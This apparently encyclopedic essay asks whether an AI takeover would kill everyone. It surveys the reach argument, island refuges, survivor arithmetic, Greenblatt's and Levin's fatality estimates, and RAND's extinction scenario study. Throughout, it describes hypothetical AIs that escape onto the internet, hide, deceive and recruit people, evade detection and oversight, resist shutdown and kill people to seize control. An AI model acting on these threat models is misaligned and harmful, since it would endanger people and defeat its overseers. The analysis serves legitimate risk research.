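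"Certainly" is too strong. Civilisation is fragile because its parts depend on one another, and the survivors of a collapse would mostly be the people who had depended least on the rest. An AI that caused the collapse would have shown that it could exploit dependence, but that skill would be much less useful against subsistence farmers. The Global Challenges Foundation also accepts that people might contain an attack by an AI that had limited intelligence or had to attack before it was ready.

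The idea that an AI could adapt to its targets is prominent in Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster. One stage is "hidden AI", when an AI has escaped onto the internet and hides from people because it can't yet take over the Earth. They also describe computer viruses that contain limited AI, adapt themselves to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing them. If such an attack took over billions of sophisticated and largely autonomous robots, they write, human extinction might follow. This scenario doesn't require a superintelligence, but the dangerous machines would have to be near the people they were meant to kill.

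*The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes a superintelligence that hacks phones and computers and uses their sensors to see and hear. It manipulates people through fake messages, videos and calls, so that they might do its work without knowing it, and it can be in many places at once. PauseAI lists these abilities but gives no evidence that they would extend to every person on Earth.

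### Five separate claims

The reach argument holds only if an AI can locate people, contact them, influence them, adapt when they hide, and keep doing so for years. An AI could have some of these abilities without the others.

The Sentinelese live on a small, mapped island in the Bay of Bengal, so they are easy to locate. But they drive visitors away and have no phones or radios, and no outsider is known to speak their language. Missile submarine crews, by contrast, can receive radio orders under water, but rival navies spend heavily on looking for their submarines and usually fail to find them.

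Influencing people requires reaching them and giving them some reason to believe what they hear. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept hiding in the hills of Lubang, a small Philippine island, for almost 29 years after the Second World War ended. Search parties looked for him and aircraft dropped leaflets announcing the peace, which he took for enemy tricks. In 1974 a young Japanese traveller went to look for him and found him within days. Onoda still refused to surrender until his former commander flew in and read him the order.

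Onoda's story supports both sides. He evaded organised searches for decades, although the searchers knew which island he was on, and leaflets didn't persuade him to surrender. Yet a stranger working alone found him, and he surrendered as soon as his former commander ordered him to. An AI that could imitate a trusted commander might have needed much less time. It might also have failed, because Onoda recalled in his memoir *No Surrender* that he distrusted the news he heard on a transistor radio he obtained in the 1960s.

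An AI can kill people without influencing them, so influence matters mainly for recruiting helpers and for persuading hidden people to reveal themselves.

Pathogens adapt too, since evolution favours variants that spread well, but they can't anticipate anything. Selection acts on how well a virus spreads among the hosts it already has, and doesn't direct it towards an island it has never reached. An AI could infer from shipping records that a boat had gone to that island.

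To keep searching for survivors for years, an AI would have to maintain its equipment and retain its reasons for searching. Software has some advantages here, because one copy can survive the loss of another. Participants at a 2009 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence noted that some computer viruses could evade elimination and had reached "cockroach intelligence", though this doesn't show that software could organise a search.

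People may also underestimate an AI's ability to act in many places at once. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about God or about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When participants retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to treat God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. They made the same mistake about Uncomp, though less often. People may likewise imagine an AI searching one hideout after another, when an AI with enough equipment could search ten thousand valleys simultaneously. But Barrett and Keil stipulated that Uncomp had its equipment, and a real AI would have to build it or take it over.

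### Survivors of other threats

In most other disasters, people survive because the harm never reaches them or because they can outlast it. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and had no deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land, and about a fifth of its population died. The virus had no way to seek out the people protected by the quarantine.

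| Threat | Likely survivors | What protects them | What pursues them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | People who avoid infection, and some who resist the disease | Isolation, early border closures, differences in immunity | Nothing, unless the attackers release something else |
| Nuclear war | About three billion people, on the estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites | Distance from the targets, and food during the cold years that follow | Nothing, once the fighting stops |
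| Large asteroid | People who can eat while dust and soot block the sunlight | Stored food, fishing, a mild local climate | Nothing |
| Climate change | People in regions that stay habitable | Time to move and adapt | Nothing, although the warming can last for centuries |
| Unfriendly AI | People it can't find or has no reason to kill | Concealment, distance from machines, the AI's indifference | The AI, for as long as it has the means and a reason |

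A threat with an empty last column could still kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. A big enough asteroid can ruin the conditions for life everywhere at once, without anything having to pursue survivors. Climate change is less likely to do this, because all of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scenarios, including the worst, leave at least some places with temperatures that people could survive.

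Human attackers could also pursue survivors. They can search, deceive and adapt, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo could in principle follow one attack with another. But people who try to kill everyone are exposed to their own weapons, need food and sleep, and sometimes change their minds. Proponents of the reach argument assume that an AI attacker would have none of these weaknesses.

### Refuges

Researchers have studied how refuges could protect some people long enough to rebuild. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argued in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) that isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many kinds of catastrophe. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018), Alexey Turchin and Brian Green argued that the great number and variety of islands raises the chance that at least one would escape a given disaster.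 They also considered using an island as the base for a nuclear submarine refuge.

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked twenty island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using published data on location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind.

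In their later study, *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023), Boyd and Wilson first assessed whether each island could feed its own people in a severe nuclear winter, then compared the islands on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu looked the most resilient. But when they examined New Zealand more closely, they found that it depends on trade, has weak points in its energy supply and can't manufacture some essential components. They warned that without better preparation, its society could break down quickly even with enough food.

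These rankings would be a poor guide to hiding from an AI. Australia and New Zealand rank high partly because of their capable institutions and modern economies, which also make them easy to find, easy to contact and more likely to obstruct an AI. An AI, unlike a pathogen, could also read the published rankings to learn which refuges are best.

A good place to hide from an AI would have few people, no network connections and no visible industry, which is almost the reverse of a good refuge. Its inhabitants might escape discovery but struggle to recover. The number and variety of islands would still help, since an AI would have to search many of them. The Global Challenges Foundation expects general disaster-reduction measures to be of little use against intelligent AIs, although they might help in the aftermath of a conflict. The distinction is sensible because food stores and repair skills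 would matter a great deal if people had stopped the AI or if it had lost interest.

### The arithmetic of survivors

A threat that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would still leave 820,000 alive. Some forecasting studies count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, and a single event would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people to reach that threshold.

A second round as effective as the first would reduce the 820,000 survivors to 82. But those survivors would be the people the first round had failed to reach, and they would probably be much harder to kill than the average person had been, so a second round might not be as effective.

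Let S₀ be the number of survivors after the initial catastrophe, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the fractions killed in later rounds. After n rounds the number left is

Sₙ = S₀ × (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

If S₀ is 820,000 and every later round kills the same fraction, the number of rounds needed to get below 5,000 depends heavily on that fraction.

| Killed in each later round | Rounds needed |
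|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 1% | 508 |

With half killed each time, the eighth round leaves about 3,200 people. Another twelve rounds would bring the expected number below one.

Pursuit could also become less effective as it went on, and if its effectiveness fell fast enough, some people would survive even if the AI persisted forever. Suppose the later rounds killed 50 per cent of the remaining survivors, then 25 per cent, then 12.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Even an endless series of rounds would leave about 237,000 people. In general, if no single round kills everyone, the number of survivors shrinks towards zero only if the sum of the fractions killed in each round grows without limit.

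A group that the AI could never reach would have a similar effect. If one in a hundred of the 820,000 survivors were permanently out of reach, 8,200 people would remain however long the AI searched.

Births would also slow the AI down. Suppose each round takes a year and kills 10 per cent of the survivors. The population would fall below 5,000 in 49 years if nobody had children, but in about 60 if it also grew by 2 per cent a year, close to the fastest rate the world as a whole has ever reached. If the AI killed only 2 per cent a year, births at that rate would almost exactly cancel the deaths. But people in hiding might have far fewer children, and hunger and disease could kill those the AI had not.

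Other considerations favour the AI. Survivors live in groups, so finding one person often means finding everyone with them. If the 820,000 lived in bands of fifty, the AI would have to find 16,400 bands. The search could also become more effective over time, because survivors could no longer hide in a valley that the AI had checked and kept under watch.

Nobody has measured any of these rates for an AI, but the calculation shows that persistence alone would not be enough for it to reach everyone. Its methods would also have to keep working on people who had already escaped them.

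### Reaching everyone or recruiting enough helpers

The strong version of the reach argument holds that an AI could find every person and kill or influence them, including people without a phone or any contact with the outside world. The argument would fail if the AI could never reach one group large enough for humanity to survive.

The weaker version requires the AI to influence only some people, who then help it build the means to pursue the rest. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes how AIs of roughly human ability might recruit them. It estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and recruit people through deception, threats or promises. Their human allies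 could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger.

This is much easier to believe than the strong version, since the AI would have to persuade thousands of people instead of billions, and could choose the most receptive. But the helpers or the AI would still need aircraft, sensors, robots or some other means of finding and reaching people who never answered a message, such as those living deep in a rainforest.

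Extinction requires the AI's human helpers to die too, so at some point the AI would have to replace them with machines and then kill them or let them die. Cold Takes lists a genuine promise to treat allies better once the AIs are in charge as one possible inducement. If the AIs kept that promise, some people would survive. The essay's claim is also broader than extinction, because it counts humanity as defeated if everyone has been "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". An AI could enslave or contain humanity without searching the rainforest for people.

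### Why pursue people who pose no threat?

A few hundred people with spears would pose little threat to an AI that controlled the world's industry and weapons, and searching for them would use resources that it could put toward its goal. This is a serious objection to the argument if the AI is indifferent to humans.

Defenders of the reach argument can answer that harmless people may not stay harmless. Their descendants might rebuild an industrial society and eventually build a rival AI. If p is the chance that a group would one day obstruct the AI, L is what the AI would then lose, and c is the cost of killing the group now, killing them looks worthwhile when

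p × L > c

Even a one-in-a-million chance of a loss would justify acting if the loss would be more than a million times greater than the resources needed to prevent it. An AI with plans for the next million years might well judge the possible loss to be that large.

But the inequality compares killing only with doing nothing. An AI could also watch the group and act if they began to build something dangerous, which might take fewer resources than killing them and would leave it free to change its mind. Since an AI that can find a group to kill them can usually also find them to watch them, the ability to locate people weakens one reason for killing them, unless watching them forever would take more resources.

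The answer also depends on when the AI acts. Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish "young AI", which is only slightly above the human level and has to fight for its survival, from mature AI that has already taken over the Earth. A young AI could have urgent reasons to kill people who might stop it, but those people would mostly be engineers, soldiers and officials, and it would have few resources left for attacking remote villages. A mature AI would have more resources to do so, but people would be less of a threat to it.

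An indifferent AI might also kill isolated people as a side effect of its projects, but then it would reach them through its industrial activity rather than through the search and persuasion that the reach argument describes.

### An AI needs infrastructure too

Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently run the power stations, mines and chip factories that provide them. If an AI caused a collapse before it could replace those people, its own computers could stop running while many people were still alive. The survivors who depended least on industry would be better able to carry on than the AI.

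One reply is that a capable AI would foresee this and prepare. Cold Takes argues that a fairly small amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AIs, perhaps underground or divided among several sites. They could add factories and robots before attacking. PauseAI adds that machines can be made of stronger materials than human bodies, can work in more environments, and don't need food or oxygen.

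The reply is convincing for an AI that already has a self-sustaining industry, but it doesn't show that such an industry would be easy to build or hide. A bunker full of servers could run for a while on stored parts, but most of today's hardware would wear out several times over during a fifty-year pursuit. The AI would need mines, refineries and factories that worked without human labour, and machines to repair them. Until it had these, it would have a strong reason to keep the economy going, and so to keep the people who run it alive.

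Armstrong assumes that an AI would attack only when it expected to win, which supports the idea that it would wait. But an AI could misjudge whether it could manage without people, or attack early because its developers were about to shut it down. It might then cause an enormous disaster but not survive long enough to pursue the people who remained.

### Reaching people exposes the AI

Every call, payment and hacked device that helps an AI reach people can leave evidence. Recruiting is especially risky because helpers can talk. If each of 1,000 recruits independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99.99 per cent. People who knew an AI was using their phones to find them could also throw the phones away.

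Someone who had been working for an unfriendly AI might believe that the employer was an ordinary company, and if they reported it, the police might record just another case of fraud. Cold Takes suggests that AIs could appear to do useful work for a company while using its servers for themselves. It says there would probably be some warning signs, but people probably wouldn't act on them in time, because in civil wars and revolutions fighting can break out very quickly once people see a chance to succeed together. An AI base with enough allies and destructive power might also deter governments from attacking it, as many fairly small countries do now.

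Detection helps most while institutions can still act on it, as when a bank freezes an account or a government shuts down a data centre. After a collapse, a family that spotted a drone overhead would have nobody to tell, though they could still move, hide or shoot at it. The risk of detection is therefore a strong objection to the early recruiting that the weaker version of the argument needs, but a much weaker objection to a search that begins after organised resistance has ended.

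## Whether an AI that had taken control would kill everyone

Organised resistance would pose little threat to an AI that had seized effectively all power. Whether anyone survived would then depend mainly on the AI's goals and on how its activities affected the planet.

### Takeover and extinction are different events

A takeover can stop short of extinction, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds that difference into a model. The clock starts at the takeover, with humanity still alive, and from then on there is an extinction hazard m(t), the risk at each moment t. The probability that humanity survives until t is

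M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

If the risk of extinction after the takeover were a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 74 per cent chance of surviving for three centuries and would last a thousand years on average. It would still die out eventually, because the cumulative risk would keep rising towards 100 per cent. Any estimate of whether an AI would kill everyone therefore needs to specify a time period.

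### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, breaks the question into parts and estimates a number for each. He warns that the notes are low-effort and very speculative. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, and about 50 per cent of people would die in expectation. The 50 per cent is an average across possible outcomes, including some in which everyone dies and some in which hardly anyone does.

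He considers three causes of death. AIs might kill people to take or keep power. Their industry might expand until it ruined the human habitat. Or they might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Whether the AIs want rapid growth, and whether they have a strong enough motive to spare people |
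| Active wish to kill | 4% | What preferences about humans the AIs acquire in training, or are paid to act on |
| The takeover itself | 5% | How powerful the AIs are, and how much killing people would help them |

The three figures add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. The 5 per cent applies only if expansion hasn't already killed everyone, so it adds a little less than five points. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and he presents them all as guesses.

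Greenblatt's result also depends on his definitions. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He counts it as death if an AI alters people without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, but not if people agree to become uploads, which are digital copies of their brains that run as software. If everyone agreed, he would not count this as extinction, even though no biological humans would be left.

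### Extinction as a side effect

Industrial expansion contributes most to the estimate, and it could kill harmless people in remote places even if an AI had no reason to pursue them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, published by the educational website AISafety.info, argues that a superintelligence in uncontested control could run an industrial economy that doubled in size much faster than the human one. The AI might cover the Earth with data centres and power plants, capture all the sun's energy or take the planet apart for raw materials. Hunter-gatherers would die along with everyone else, even if the AI didn't know they existed.

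Nate Soares makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans can take the energy and material in Earth's living things as well as in the sun and the asteroids. He is responding to the common objection that the sun and the asteroids hold far more of both. If the AI surrounded the sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze.

Waste heat offers a way to check the side-effect argument against physics, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used a simple model of a planet's energy balance to study how growing energy use would warm it. They weren't writing about AI, but their formula applies to any industry on the Earth's surface:

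ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the present average surface temperature (288 K), S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the fraction of it that the Earth reflects (0.3), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. Today Q is only about 0.04 watts. The formula gives these values for the thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss:

| Warming | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today |
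|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 500 times | 9 |
| 12 K | Large regions too hot for humans | 1,050 times | 10 |
| 42 K | The planet starts to lose its liquid water | 4,300 times | 12 |

An economy growing at 2 per cent a year, about the average rate since 1800, would take around 420 years to double twelve times, while one that doubled every year would take twelve years. Going from large uninhabitable regions to a planet that is losing its water takes only two more doublings, so a rapidly growing machine economy could soon eliminate the places where survivors had taken refuge.

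The model is deliberately crude, but its main result doesn't depend much on the details. Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power or fossil fuels do, but by Balbi and Lingam's formula, using it would allow fewer than two extra doublings. Where the growth happens matters much more. Factories in space wouldn't warm the Earth, and an AI with any reason to keep the planet habitable could build most of its industry there.

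AISafety.info states that its conclusion assumes the AI takes control without being stopped partway and does not care about humans even a little, whether for their own sake or because of some deal. Much of the disagreement is about the last assumption.

### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt agrees that AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. But he thinks even a tiny motive might prevent this, because the AIs would give up so little by sparing people. They could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, then build them, move people in, and continue expanding. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

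Delay reduces how much of the universe an AI could ever reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of range. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the part that a civilisation could still influence. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. An AI that delayed by a month would therefore lose about one part in sixty billion of what it could reach. Keeping the Earth itself habitable might take up to three years on Greenblatt's figures, and the AI would still lose less than a billionth.

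The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on honouring gods whose existence they doubt.

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would fail to protect them at about 20 per cent. That gives

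0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. He then adjusts for the possibilities that the motive is strong or that the AIs don't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including the 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

The motive to keep people alive could come from the AIs' own preferences or from trade. An AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would offer something in exchange for them. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate benefit each other because each predicts that the other will do the same. In the discussion of his notes, he says that about 60 per cent of his confidence in a small motive comes from trade and 40 per cent from the AIs' own preferences. The part based on trade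 is weakly supported, since nobody knows whether such trading partners exist or what they would want. Another participant points out that some of them might prefer frozen copies of people to living ones.

Greenblatt became less optimistic during that discussion. He put the chance that AIs would care enough about humans for their own reasons at 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75 per cent, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 per cent, close to his original 85. He accepts that they are correlated, which lowers the total, and the conditions on trade lower it further. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, to about 35 per cent.

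A more practical motive for sparing people is that they make useful things. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than humans and chooses whether to trade with them or steal from them. In the model, unrestrained theft reduces the AI's future income if people can flee. If they can't flee, the AI takes some of what they make but not all. If they threaten to produce only enough to live on, a patient AI does better by paying them in advance.

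These incentives disappear once machines can do all human work at lower cost. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses remain today mostly because some people like them, which brings back the question of whether an AI would care about humans.

### When a small motive is not enough

A small motive to spare people would do little to protect them from an impatient AI. If an AI valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the value it could otherwise get. That is fifty million times more than it would lose from distant galaxies moving out of reach in that month. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because the AI would gain less from a long struggle for power and have more reason to accept a deal with humans.

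An AI could lose even more by delaying if it is competing with other AIs. If two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to build shelters for people, the other becomes twice as large and the first AI's share of the total falls from a half to a third. Almost nothing is lost overall, but the AI that stopped ends up with a third less than it would have had. Christiano considered conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to slow down together, and systems capable of taking over the world might be good at making such agreements, but that is another assumption.

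An AI might also neglect a goal it cared about only slightly. Greenblatt observes that human organisations hardly ever do a good job on goals that matter very little to them, even when those goals need few resources. He thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion might do better, and he considers neglect plausible but unlikely.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares argues that making an AI care about people a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but it might satisfy that preference better by replacing existing people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes compares this to someone who wants a pet and is content with a plush toy.

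Another objection is that caring slightly about something doesn't necessarily mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1 per cent of it for apples.

Numbers from a comment on Greenblatt's notes illustrate how an AI that places some value on human lives could still let everyone die. Suppose it values each life at 1 unit and the best use of a star at 1,000. The eight billion people alive are worth as much to it as eight million stars, so it would not kill them to gain one solar system. But a galaxy of a hundred billion stars is worth 12,500 times as much to it as all of them, so it would let them die if sparing them meant giving up even one galaxy.

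In general, if V is the value of everything the AI could reach, c is the fraction it would lose by sparing people, and H is the value it places on their survival, the AI spares them only if

H > c × V

A tiny c doesn't guarantee this, because V may be enormous. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which the AI is willing to give up a billionth of its resources however large they turn out to be. He argues that most humans wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answer that this may be peculiar to human minds. Greenblatt's argument is sound for an AI that cares in this way, but the small share of resources needed to spare people gives no reason to expect that an AI would.

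The estimate depends heavily on how likely the AI is to have a sufficient motive to spare people. If that chance were 10 per cent instead of 85, and the chance that the motive fails stayed at 20 per cent, the chance of people being spared for this reason would fall from 68 per cent to 8 per cent.

If an AI would act on a faint wish to keep people because doing so takes few resources, it might equally act on a faint wish to use the Earth for something else, such as an ecosystem without people. Greenblatt answers that the AI could keep people alive elsewhere with few resources, but that would not save them if it specifically wanted them gone.

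He considers such a wish unlikely but not negligible. Humans feature prominently in AI training, so an AI could develop strange preferences about them. But he expects that most AIs would, on reflection, want something less specific. Someone might also pay an AI to harm people or to threaten to. He estimates an 8 per cent chance that these possibilities together would cause many deaths, including the 4 per cent chance of extinction.

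### Killing to win

Even an AI that preferred to keep people alive might kill many of them while fighting for control. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill about 25 per cent of people in expectation. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more, because they would find it harder to ensure victory without doing so, and failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing.

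In the discussion of the notes, Greenblatt adds that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that this probably carries over to AI. Other participants object that coup leaders usually want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, whereas an AI might need neither. The objection weakens the comparison considerably, but it doesn't show that killing everyone would help an AI win. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve its chances any more than killing 30 per cent. The last survivors would mostly be people who could do little to resist, which is a reason to put the chance of extinction at this stage well below the chance of mass death.

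### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin expects a superintelligence to cause either relatively few deaths or near-total extermination, and thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in between. He argues that people who learned that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans would fight desperately, so they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, the survivors would have very little protection.

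This is a good objection to scenarios in which billions of people die without resisting while the AI builds factories around them. It is less convincing if the AI moves people into shelters before the damage becomes severe, or if it is already too powerful for their resistance to matter to it.

Levin also compares extermination to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. However, the passengers on an airliner are all in the same crash, whereas humanity is widely dispersed. The comparison fits a disaster that changes the whole planet, such as extreme waste heat, much better than a war.

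His own guess is a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do. These figures cover futures with and without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

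The 89 per cent follows if takeovers make up exactly the first two groups, and if half of humanity dies on average in the second:

(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89

On that reading, a takeover that kills hardly anyone has zero probability. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. Levin's 29 per cent also includes the outcome in which a captive remnant survives, so his probability that everyone dies must be lower.

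## Scenario studies: whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone

Greenblatt and Levin estimated what would happen to people if AIs took over. A separate question is whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. The best-known study of that question comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

### How RAND tested the idea

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer also described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

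One scenario study examined how an AI might exploit three dangers that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. It considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction, however many people died in it.

Studying specific scenarios has an advantage over arguing about superintelligence in general, because some limits on an attack don't depend on the attacker's intelligence. Nobody can predict the plans of something much cleverer than any human, but a warhead releases the same energy whoever launches it, and the world has the same amount of farmland to contaminate.

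The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that only might kill everyone doesn't contradict it. The study couldn't have proved the hypothesis either, because even if all three scenarios had clearly fallen short of extinction, a fourth might not have. It is therefore wrong to cite RAND as having shown that AI can't cause extinction.

### Nuclear war, disease and deliberate warming

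Nuclear war was the scenario RAND was most confident humanity would survive. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

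An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), quotes another finding from the RAND report, that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because the command systems have strict safeguards. RAND warned that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI gained unauthorised access. A government could weaken these safeguards within a few years, but the argument about survivors would still hold, at least while arsenals stay near their present size.

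Not everyone agrees that there would be survivors. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats to human health and attributed "extinction potential" to two, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, though it considered both unlikely. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's reasoning that nuclear war would cause famine in every region, including those far from the fighting. But famine could affect every region without killing everyone, a distinction RAND addresses directly.

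RAND took disease more seriously. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave far more than that. But his team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be much deadlier. The main obstacle would then be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they heard about the pandemic, which an AI would have to infect or kill some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, says the researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

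RAND started from sceptical premises but ended up at the argument that AI could reach everyone. Most of the uncertainty about disease is about whether an AI could reach people who were deliberately avoiding contact.

RAND's most troubling conclusion was that someone could make the planet too hot for people everywhere by deliberately producing certain industrial gases on an enormous scale. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The researchers called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles if necessary.

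Dispersal would not protect people in this case, because every refuge would warm along with the rest of the planet and nobody would have to search for survivors. But production on that scale would need a large industry, which people would have time to notice and stop. The researchers also admitted that AI's role was unclear. A government could, in principle, do the same thing without AI. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that humans are too widely dispersed to kill, but much weaker evidence that an AI would kill them.

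RAND also considered combinations of threats. An attacker could use one method to make up for the limits of another. A population large enough to recover might also die out in the next natural disaster because the first catastrophe had left it so vulnerable. Survivor counts alone can therefore make the remaining population look safer than it would be.

In all three scenarios, the researchers found extinction implausible unless somebody intended it. That finding doesn't extend to industrial expansion, which contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate and could overheat the Earth without anyone intending it.

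### The four capabilities

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction.

1. **An objective to cause extinction.** The AI has to want this outcome and keep working towards it when easier goals, such as power, are already within reach.
2. **Control of key physical systems.** It needs to act on the world through whatever creates the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants, and not just through text on a screen.
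3. **The ability to persuade people and avoid detection.** People would have to do some of the work, probably without understanding its purpose, and nobody could discover the plan early enough to stop it.
4. **The ability to carry on without humans.** As society collapsed, the people who maintain power stations and data centres would die or stop work, but the AI would still have to deal with the survivors.

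The list is useful because it gives people specific things to look for and try to prevent. If RAND is right, blocking one of the four would be enough. For example, a government that couldn't tell what an AI's goals were could still keep it away from weapons.

But the four are not fully independent. An AI that was very good at persuasion could get people to connect it to physical systems, and one with enough robots would not need humans for help or maintenance. Treating the four as independent would make the total probability too low, as it would with the six steps of the extinction claim.

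It's also doubtful that all four requirements are necessary. For the warming scenario, The Sociable lists only three: organising the manufacture, concealing it, and having the objective. It leaves out the ability to run without people, probably rightly, because gases already in the atmosphere would go on trapping heat after the AI's last computer had failed. The objective isn't always necessary either, if people can die as a side effect.

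RAND set aside the question of whether an AI would try to kill everyone, but the first capability it lists as a requirement is the objective of doing so. It is odd to call an objective a capability, and the study gives no probability that an AI would have this one. The objective could also come from a person. According to the Associated Press, the report's outline of a biological attack had humans overseeing it and carrying it out, which would be misuse of AI rather than an attack by an unfriendly AI.

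Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar list of what AI would have to get much better at before a loss of control: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list overlaps with RAND's second and third requirements but leaves out the wish to kill everyone and the ability to manage without people. An AI could have every ability on the Axios list and still depend on people to keep its power station running.

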